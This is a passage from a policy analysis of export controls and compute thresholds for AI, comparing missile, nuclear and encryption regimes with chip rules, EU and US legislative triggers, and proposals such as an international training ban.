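*Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of a handbook on the annex, warns that this inherent capability may differ greatly from the manufacturer's specification. A second, less strict category covers missiles that can fly 300 kilometres only with a lighter payload, because chemical and biological weapons can weigh much less than nuclear ones.

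The trade-off rule was hard to apply because the original annex did not define range or payload. In 1998 France announced the sale of the Black Shaheen cruise missile to the United Arab Emirates, over American objections. Arms Control Wonk's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011) reports that France and Britain, which developed the missile together, calculated its range at sea level. Cruise missiles use less fuel at higher altitudes, and American intelligence put the range at more than 400 kilometres.

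In 2002 MTCR members agreed to measure range using "the most fuel-efficient flight profile", according to the Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes*. The measurement also assumes full tanks and disregards operating restrictions, so a manufacturer can't lower the figure by promising that the buyer will fly short missions. In 2004 GAO found that members still disagreed about whether particular missiles could be modified to fly further.

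BrahMos, a cruise missile that Russia and India developed together, had an advertised range of 290 kilometres, just below the limit. A Russian defence official said that a buyer could easily extend the range. After India joined the MTCR in 2016, it tested a version with a range of about 450 kilometres.

The regime has also lost leverage over drones, because refusing a sale is less useful when other countries will sell instead. In 2020 the United States began treating some drones in the strictest category as if they belonged in the lower one, provided they flew no faster than 800 kilometres per hour (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*). In September 2025 it went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025)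 reports that an American official said the aim was to become the leading supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. BIS eased other drone controls in August 2026, partly because buyers could get the same items elsewhere (Steptoe, *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*). The limits of 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms stayed the same throughout.

### Trading arithmetic for memory bandwidth

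A missile's owner can remove part of the warhead to get more range, but a chip's owner can't remove arithmetic units to get more memory bandwidth. The chip's designer can trade arithmetic for bandwidth, however, and programmers can partly substitute one for the other. For example, a small model can predict the next several tokens and a large model can check them all in a single pass, which uses more arithmetic but reads the large model's weights less often.

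Engineers estimate the result with a simple formula:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the program does per byte it reads. When a model with 8-bit weights generates text for one user, I is about 2. An H20 can then do about 8 trillion operations per second, an H100 6.7 trillion and an A100 4.1 trillion. In training, I is usually high enough that P limits speed.

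A regulator could judge each chip on the work that suits it best, just as missile rules measure a missile on its most fuel-efficient route. It could compare the chip's arithmetic and bandwidth with those of a reference chip and use the higher ratio. The table uses the A100 as the reference and includes a combined score, the square root of the product of the two ratios.

| Chip | TPP (A100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (A100 = 1) | Combined score |
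|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3.17 | 1.64 | 2.28 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.47 | 1.96 | 0.96 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 1.34 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The combined score would be a mistake because low arithmetic performance offsets high bandwidth, which puts the H20 just below the A100. If the higher of the two ratios is used instead, the H20 scores 1.96 and would be covered. The other three chips already exceed the A100's TPP, so the bandwidth test would not add them to the entry. BIS's January 2026 review policy already applies its two limits separately, but only to chips within 3A090.

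Static memory inside the processor, the main strength of IBM's NorthPole, is harder to count. Each of the 64 cores in an ordinary Xeon 8592+ has a small memory that it can read at up to 64 bytes per clock cycle. At 2.9 gigahertz, the cores' combined bandwidth is about 11,900 GB/s, close to NorthPole's 13,000. A simple limit on total bandwidth that covers NorthPole could therefore easily cover ordinary server processors too. Timing both chips on a standard language model would distinguish them better.

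A chip rule equivalent to the MTCR's treatment of operating restrictions would count a chip's full speed if a customer could restore it with new software. If the manufacturer had permanently disabled the circuits, as Nvidia did for its China chips, the rule would not count the full speed, because the chip could no longer reach it.

### Parts with a special design

Some rules define an item by what its maker designed it to do, and their scope depends heavily on the wording. In the MTCR annex, a part is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use. "Designed or modified" also covers a part adapted for missiles that has other uses, such as a coated pump that can handle other corrosive fluids. "Capable of" covers any suitable part, whatever its designer intended.

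United States export rules define "specially designed" more broadly. An item meets the definition if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance, according to BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*. A part can also meet it simply because it is for use in or with a controlled product. This would cover many ordinary parts, so the definition then excludes some of them.

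According to BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), screws and bolts are always exempt from the control, even if an engineer designed them for a weapon. In another of its examples, a fuel pump from an ordinary civilian aircraft in production stays exempt if a manufacturer changes its shape only to make it fit a military aircraft, but loses this exemption if the manufacturer also changes how it performs. An exporter may have to apply the definition three times, once under the munitions rules and twice under BIS's. ION, which makes equipment for seismic surveys, complained in 2012 that the proposed definition would tighten controls on industry.

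This method would work badly for AI hardware. If BIS had controlled high-bandwidth memory only when it was "specially designed" for AI accelerators, the release for ordinary products could have freed it for export once a company used the same memory in an uncontrolled network device that was in production. BIS avoided this problem by defining the memory in terms of its bandwidth per square millimetre. However, entry 3A090 uses a design test to decide which chips are for data centres, and the RTX 4090 D is treated more leniently as a result.

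The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, keeps two control lists, one based on design and the other on performance. The "trigger list" covers nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, and exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for international safeguards. Members added the second list, which covers dual-use goods, in 1992, after inspectors discovered how heavily Iraq's nuclear-weapons programme had relied on industrial equipment.

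Frequency changers show why the group needs both lists. They supply electricity at the high frequencies that drive uranium centrifuges, but factories also use them for fast machine tools. The trigger list covers those designed for centrifuges. A buyer could order an industrial model instead, so the dual-use list covers any that provides at least 40 volt-amperes of multiphase power at 600 hertz or more, with frequency control better than 0.2 per cent. It also covers software and codes that unlock this performance in a machine that would otherwise fall short. A similar clause for chips would prevent a company from exporting a slow accelerator and later selling the customer a code to speed it up.

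### What the exporter knows

A catch-all control covers an unlisted item if the exporter knows that the buyer will put it to a prohibited use. Under US rules, exporters also count as knowing if they are aware of a high probability of such use or deliberately ignore warning signs. In principle, such a rule covers any substitute, including chips not yet invented.

In June 2003 a New Zealander reported buying the parts for a home-made cruise missile from American suppliers, to show how a terrorist could do it. None of the parts were on a control list. GAO found that the sales broke no American export rule, because the catch-all rule for unlisted missile parts applied only to 12 named projects and 20 countries. The rule also excluded missiles below 300 kilometres in range and 500 kilograms in payload, although a terrorist would hardly need that much of either. BIS later widened the rule.

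Even a wider rule is hard to enforce. American officials told GAO that they had to prove what an exporter knew and intended, and that they couldn't tell from shipping documents what a component was for. Buyers could also hide their links to a weapons programme. Between 1998 and 2002, the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, issued 2,490 licences for goods useful in cruise missiles or drones, but completed only 29 checks after delivery, equal to about 1 per cent of the licences. It checked so few licensed sales that it was unlikely to find many unlicensed ones. According to the Arms Control Association, Commerce also warned that any change should avoid "unnecessary burdens on U.S. trade".

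BIS can remove an exporter's doubts by sending it a letter saying it needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's H20. These letters are also useful while officials prepare a general rule. In November 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had told TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Two months later, BIS published its presumption that advanced chips from foundries need a licence, which also applied to TSMC's competitors.

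The November 2026 rule on remote access also depends on what the exporter knows, but because the rule sets a numerical limit, the exporter does not have to judge whether a particular model would be dangerous.

### Encryption key lengths

Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. For much of the 1990s, American companies could export mass-market encryption software easily only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, it could go through all the keys in a 40-bit system in

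2⁴⁰ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 12 seconds.

Trying all the keys in a 56-bit system would take about nine days. Under the old export limit, American companies could therefore sell foreign customers only products that an amateur could soon break, while foreign competitors sold stronger ones.

Later that year the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control symmetric encryption, in which both sides of a conversation share a key, only when the key is longer than 56 bits. They set the limit at 64 bits for mass-market products, then removed that limit in 2000. The 56-bit threshold is still on their list, but phones and web browsers routinely use 128 or 256 bits, so read alone it would cover almost every modern device.

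The mass-market exception prevents that. It generally applies to products that shops or websites sell to the public without restriction, that customers can install without much help, and whose encryption they can't easily change. In the United States, makers of some products must still submit them to BIS for review. The exception has let governments keep an obsolete number without disrupting ordinary trade.

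Copying this exception for AI chips would be dangerous. Ten thousand graphics cards can do ten thousand times as much arithmetic as one, whereas extra copies of an encryption program don't make its encryption harder to break. If shops could sell any card without restriction, a buyer could assemble a large cluster from retail purchases. An exception for chips would therefore need a limit on how many each customer could buy, and someone would have to add up each customer's purchases from different shops.

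Limits based on key length also don't carry over to some new encryption methods. The Wassenaar limit is 512 bits for RSA, a widely used system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number. That limit can't be applied to newer systems based on geometric problems called lattices, which contain no such number. Wassenaar members agreed in 2018 to add lattices and several other post-quantum methods by name. BIS would have to do something similar for analog chips, since its 2023 formula assumes digital multiplication.

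### China's draft list of AI technologies

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Because the draft lists technologies rather than devices, a company could not avoid the controls by running a restricted model on Nvidia chips instead of Huawei's. Unlike a limit on chip speed, the list could also cover know-how, such as a method for training with fewer operations.

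*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but doesn't cover foreigners' access through a website, app or programming interface. A Chinese company would need permission to install such a model in a Malaysian data centre, but not to serve Malaysian customers from China. This protects the technology while letting the company sell access to it. It would not stop foreign developers from training their own models on the model's answers.

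The draft also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. These exemptions reduce the burden on researchers but leave the technology that is easiest to copy uncontrolled. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

China has used a technology list this way before. In August 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating the sale of TikTok's American business, China added methods of recommending personalised content to an existing list. ByteDance said it would comply, which gave Beijing influence over the transfer of an algorithm that customs inspections could not have detected.

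It can be hard to tell whether a listed technology has been transferred. An engineer can explain a training method in a video call, and two companies may disagree about whether a modified method is still the one on the list. Companies already face this uncertainty. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that they must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

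### Comparing the methods

The older regimes seldom rely on one definition. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses purpose to define what is illegal and schedules of chemicals to direct inspections. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adds performance figures to cover equipment that its maker can plausibly claim was designed for an innocent use. The table shows a separate assessment of each method, based on its record and on how well it would work for AI hardware and algorithms.

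| Method | Coverage of substitutes | Legal certainty | Ease of enforcement | Burden on civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (general purpose criterion) | Very wide, including unknown items | Low when an item has many uses | Hard; depends on inspection or intelligence | Light if authorities accept stated purposes |
| Named items (chemical schedules) | Poor; a small change can escape the list | High for specialists | Fairly easy once inspectors can identify the item | Light if the list is narrow |
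| Trade-off between parameters (range and payload) | Good for variants of a known design | Moderate; members have disputed the measurements | Moderate; needs engineers and tests | Moderate |
| Design ("specially designed") | Weak for general-purpose goods | Moderate, after a long analysis | Moderate; needs design and production records | Light for common parts, heavier for specialised ones |
| Knowledge (catch-all controls and letters) | Very wide | Low without a letter, high with one | Hard; depends on proof of what the exporter knew | Light for most sales, but exporters must check buyers |
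| One number (encryption key length) | Poor when methods change | High | Easy | Grows as ordinary products improve, unless they are exempt |
| Technologies (China's draft list) | Good across devices, but not for published methods | Low where descriptions are broad | Hard; transfers can be invisible | Potentially heavy for research and foreign business |

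## Drafting compute rules that can be updated

The regimes for chemicals, missiles and encryption lasted partly because their members kept amending them. Compute rules need amending more often, because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold a year and chip designers respond to a new limit within months. Proposals for keeping the rules current range from letting a regulator change one number to adopting a treaty that would also restrict research.

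### Letting a regulator change the number

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for setting the new threshold.

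The threshold could also be raised or lowered. Article 51(3) lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to amend it, which suggests lowering it, but keeping up with the state of the art means raising it. In late 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the compute threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators, but it doesn't let the Commission change the Act's definitions, including that of a floating-point operation. To cover models trained in integer arithmetic, the Commission would have to add a separate indicator or ask legislators to amend the Act.

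California has considered stronger powers but not enacted them. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, according to the California Legislature. An earlier version of SB 53, the law now in force, let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). The law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. By early December 2026, neither the EU nor California had set a new threshold.

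Companies can fairly object that they plan large training runs long in advance and need to know which duties will apply. A regulator could meet this objection by applying each change only to runs that start at least six months later. Inaction by the regulator is harder to prevent, but a law could at least require it to publish a decision every year, with reasons, even if it leaves the threshold unchanged.

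### Indexing the number automatically

With an index, the number changes even if the regulator does nothing. The hard part is choosing what to tie it to.

A frontier rule could follow the largest training run to date:

T(t) = s × C_max(t)

The threshold, T, is a fixed share, s, of C_max, the compute used in the largest run. With a share of 10 per cent and Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. But one wasteful run would raise the threshold and release many of the developer's rivals from their duties. Basing the threshold on the fifth-largest run reported to the regulator would make it steadier.

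The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set its increases in advance instead. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. Certain approved data-centre companies could have built up computing power in each country to a limit that rose on a published schedule. The limit was to start at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s), triple within a year and reach 5,064 million (320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep the companies about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

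Developers cannot manipulate limits that change on a fixed schedule, and buyers know those limits years ahead. But the schedule is only as good as the forecast behind it, and BIS declined to set any figures beyond 2027.

To keep tracking the same level of danger, a compute threshold has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. A threshold that starts at 10²⁶ would fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years if legislators assumed threefold gains a year, and to 10²³ if they assumed tenfold gains. A threshold of 10²³ would cover Llama 3 8B. Estimates of the yearly gain differ so much that no legislature should write one into a statute.

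*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring the gain in algorithmic efficiency instead of assuming it. An expert panel would lower the threshold when a model reached a reference score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model. For example, if the threshold were 10²⁶ and a new model reached that score with 3 × 10²⁵, the panel would lower the threshold to 3 × 10²⁵, or further to add a safety margin.

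This is the best of the three indexes for a fixed danger, but it relies on developers disclosing their compute. Distilled models could also make training seem to need less compute than it does, because their own training compute leaves out the teacher's. The panel should therefore ignore distilled models or count the teacher's compute too.

### Exempting models weaker than open ones

The January 2025 rule also created a control on model weights, ECCN 4E091. It covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more whose developers had not published the weights. BIS would normally have denied applications to export these weights outside a group of 18 allies. The control extended to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, but foreigners could still use any model through an app or programming interface.

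BIS exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open one. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model's weights when they could download a stronger model for free. At the time, BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the exemption for closed models would have mattered only once one was released.

BIS's explanation compares how powerful the models are, but Note 2 to the entry, as the Bureau of Industry and Security describes it, compares training operations. Under the note, a closed model is exempt if its developer used fewer operations than "the number needed to train" a model as capable as the best open one. The two tests can give different answers. Suppose that the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and scores 70 on a combined set of benchmarks:

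| Closed model | BIS's explanation | Note 2, if "needed" means what the open developer used | Note 2, if "needed" means the best current method, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁶ operations, score 60 | Exempt | Controlled | Controlled |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, score 80 | Controlled | Exempt | Controlled |

On the first reading of Note 2, an efficient developer could freely export a model much stronger than any open one. On the second reading, the exemption shrinks as methods improve. Once the best method needs fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the exemption covers only models that the main threshold already leaves out. BIS should have compared benchmark scores directly, since that was its stated aim and the note already relied on benchmarks.

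Under a separate note, modified open models stayed exempt if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the figure in Note 2, whichever was higher. This avoided controlling every company that adapted an open model, and the limit scaled with the strength of the models available.

A relative threshold is a sensible response to loss of leverage because it stops a regulator from restricting something anyone can download. But a single public release can remove the control from many closed models at once, even dangerous ones, and a foreign laboratory could do this deliberately. BIS could answer that keeping the weaker weights secret would no longer protect anyone. That is a good argument for export controls but a poor one for safety duties, since a company should still report a serious incident even when a stronger model is public.

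BIS never enforced the control. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. Pillsbury notes that companies had to judge the legal risk themselves in the meantime. A rule that anticipates revision should also specify what applies while a replacement is pending.

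### "And", "or" and the price of training

A rule that joins several thresholds with "and" covers an item only if the item meets all of them, so a designer can avoid the rule by staying below whichever threshold is easiest to miss. Nvidia did this in 2022 when it slowed the A100's links. If the rule uses "or" instead, the product must fall below every threshold to avoid it.

Under the January 2025 rule, BIS officials would check whether chips in notified shipments to China had either a TPP above 2,800 or a memory bandwidth above 1,000 GB/s. These criteria applied only to chips that 3A090 already covered, so they didn't close the gap that let the H20 through.

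Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists factors such as the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users, any of which can support a decision to designate a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 draft law by Chinese scholars that also would have covered foundation models that reached a certain level on any one of three measures (compute, parameters or scale of use).

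The usual objection to joining limits with "or" is that the rule covers too much, because ordinary products eventually pass at least one limit. The regulator can reduce the burden by applying lighter duties to models that pass only one limit and full duties to models that pass several. Joining limits with "and" is reasonable where every limit is hard to avoid.

To be covered by SB 1047, a model had to take both more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations implies that $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶, so the cost test would have set the effective threshold from the start. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations 2.1 years later. The cost test would therefore have implicitly raised the compute threshold as chips improved.

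The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that only new legislation could have changed the $100 million figure. The state agency's annual update could not have corrected this drift.

Unlike a limit on operations, a cost limit doesn't depend on the type of arithmetic. A developer who spent $200 million training on analog chips would exceed a cost limit without anyone having to define an analog operation. A law could therefore cover models that exceed either a compute limit or a cost limit. It would need a standard way to price computing on chips the developer owns, such as the market rent for similar hardware. For unusual hardware, it might have to use the developer's actual spending.

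### Presumptions and capability tests

A rebuttable presumption puts the burden of proof on the better-informed party. The EU applies one to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and BIS applies one to advanced chips from foundries.

BIS could extend its presumption to analog hardware. It could presume, for instance, that any analog chip able to store more than 50 million weights reaches the TPP limit of 4,800, unless a laboratory test on a standard language model shows otherwise. Officials could then control a chip without first settling its bit length. A small company might be unable to afford the test, but an exemption for research samples would help.

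Presumptions work only where a regulator deals with the company concerned, and one attached to a threshold doesn't reach the models below it.

Capability tests can cover models below a compute threshold, whatever hardware or method their developers used. Al Ramiah and colleagues oppose using them as the main trigger, because evaluators can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of. Tests also come too late to stop a training run, so they are better for designating smaller models after training than for deciding which developers must report before it.

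### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate companies rather than individual models. The rules would apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. They argue that many of the risks arise from how a company behaves, including how it protects its model weights and uses unreleased models internally.

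This design copes well with most technical substitution because a large developer stays covered even if it distils a model, relies on heavy inference, splits a run between sites or changes its hardware. Auditors can also check spending more easily than computing operations. But the trigger misses a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, and algorithmic progress will make that more common. Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that the largest developers will usually reach dangerous capabilities first. That is a reason to start with them but not to ignore everyone else, so a developer trigger also needs a capability test.

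Revenue is a worse measure of size than spending. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, required a "frontier developer" to have revenue above $50 million. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", because a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train the largest models and have no duties under the draft.

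### Triggers in the federal bills

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act partly closes that loophole. In the July 2026 version, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the triggers were:

| Tier | Trigger | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Published safety framework, annual audit |
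| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent body |

*The FRONTIER Act* measures revenue and spending over 36 months, includes affiliates, and counts AI spending regardless of how the company treats it in its accounts. But the higher tiers still apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion before earning anything would owe transparency and incident reports but no safety framework or audit.

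The July bill also let a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising them would make sense for a rule aimed at frontier models, especially as JD Supra cites a projection of over 200 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2030. However, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes also needs thresholds that can be lowered. Even the power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk applied only to models above 10²⁶ operations.

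The Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for leaving technical standards to licensed assessors, who can adapt as practice changes. This keeps the duties flexible for the companies already covered, roughly five in the top tier according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It doesn't help decide which companies should be covered.

Another bill, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Requiring this approval would give legislators firm control and make quick changes to the definition unlikely.

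*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two newer proposals alongside a revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop models. CAISI could then limit compute directly and adjust the limits for each company. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and efficiency would improve about fivefold in that time even at 3× a year.

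None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could set a lower threshold. The July version of FRONTIER would have prevented states from imposing new duties on the same subjects.

### The MIRI treaty

In 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed an international agreement that would go much further. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The training limit is less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used for V3 and about one five-hundredth of the estimated compute for Grok 4.

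In the system Barnett describes, states would track chip production so that new chips went only to monitored data centres, and would check that operators had not tampered with the monitoring. Each state could verify that the others complied. Companies could keep running existing models, and some small or narrow training runs could continue. States would also restrict research that improved general AI capabilities or made it easier to train models across many sites.

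The argument for restricting research is that it would slow the algorithmic progress that lets unmonitored clusters train increasingly capable models. Lowering the limit on cluster size would only postpone the problem. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of peak perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, so an unmonitored site at the limit would need five years to reach 10²⁴. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the same site could train an equally capable model in one year after only about 18 months of progress. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, it could do so after five months of progress.

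Barnett adds that if a dangerous model were trained despite the ban, a state might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk.

One argument against restricting research on training efficiency is that this research also makes AI cheaper for hospitals and universities, and many of the same methods are useful for studying how to make models safe. Officials would also have to decide which papers and experiments advance general capabilities, often before the researchers knew the result. The United States has kept nuclear-weapons research secret since 1946, but that field has far fewer civilian uses.

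Verification is also weaker for ideas than for chips. A state with a classified programme would gain more by cheating the longer everyone else obeyed the treaty. States expecting a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand. Barnett replies that other governments might notice if a state recruited many top researchers into secret work. That risk of detection makes a large secret programme harder to hide but offers little protection against a small one.

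Research restrictions would be disproportionate for licensing or reporting rules, where missing some models is tolerable, but they are nearly unavoidable for a lasting ban. Whether to accept them depends mainly on how likely it is that a model trained soon after the ban would cause a catastrophe, and compute figures can't establish that likelihood.

### Four hard cases

Each design can be applied to the same four cases:

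- An efficient small model takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and matches much larger ones on dangerous tasks.
- A developer trains a model on analog chips, doing work equal to 2 × 10²⁶ digital operations. Nobody can do this yet.
- Volunteers link 60 sites of 16 H100s each. At 40 per cent of peak, they perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year.
- A Chinese company trains a model in China on 10,000 Ascend 950s. At 30 per cent of peak, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 77 days.

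For designs that use an operations threshold, the table assumes it starts at 10²⁵. It also assumes a cost limit of $100 million and a developer limit of $1 billion a year.

| Design | Efficient small model | Analog accelerator | Linked small sites | Chinese cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator revises the number | Gap until it falls below 3 × 10²⁴ | Gap | Covered, but sites are hard to find | Leverage only if the company wants to sell abroad |
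| Index to the largest runs | Growing gap | Gap | Gap once the number passes 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Same |
| Index to efficiency | Covered after a delay | Gap | Covered, but hard to find | Same |
| Exemption below the best open model | Gap | Gap | Gap if the best open model needed more compute | Same, and a Chinese open release can exempt others |
| Compute and cost | Gap | Gap | Gap | Little leverage |
| Compute or cost | Gap | Covered if costly enough | Covered, but hard to find | Leverage only if the company wants to sell abroad |
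| Presumption about chips or customers | Gap | Covered | Covered only if rented | No leverage |
| Capability test | Covered once tested | Covered once tested | Covered once tested | Leverage only if the company wants to sell abroad |
| Developer spending | Gap for a small company | Covered for a large company | Gap | Leverage only if the company wants to sell abroad |
| MIRI treaty | Prohibited | Depends on how states count analog work | Prohibited, but hard to find | Covered only if China joins |

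Drafters can cover analog hardware in advance with a digital-equivalent count for training compute and a presumption for chips, neither of which would burden anyone now.

To catch the efficient small model, regulators need a capability test as well as a low reporting threshold. If they instead lowered the threshold for full duties below 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they would cover many harmless models just to include one dangerous model.

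A rule that counts total operations gives the regulator legal authority over the linked sites but no information about them, because the volunteers own their chips and no cloud company has a contract that reveals the total. Barnett mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, so that each site would struggle to hold a large model. Internet providers could also look for the regular exchange of updates between sites, although a careful operator might disguise it.

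Drafting affects the Chinese cluster least. The European Commission can fine a company that offers its model in Europe, and American officials could bar a model from their market, but neither can stop a company from training and using a model in China. To go further than the existing limits on memory and chipmaking equipment, a foreign government would need China's agreement.
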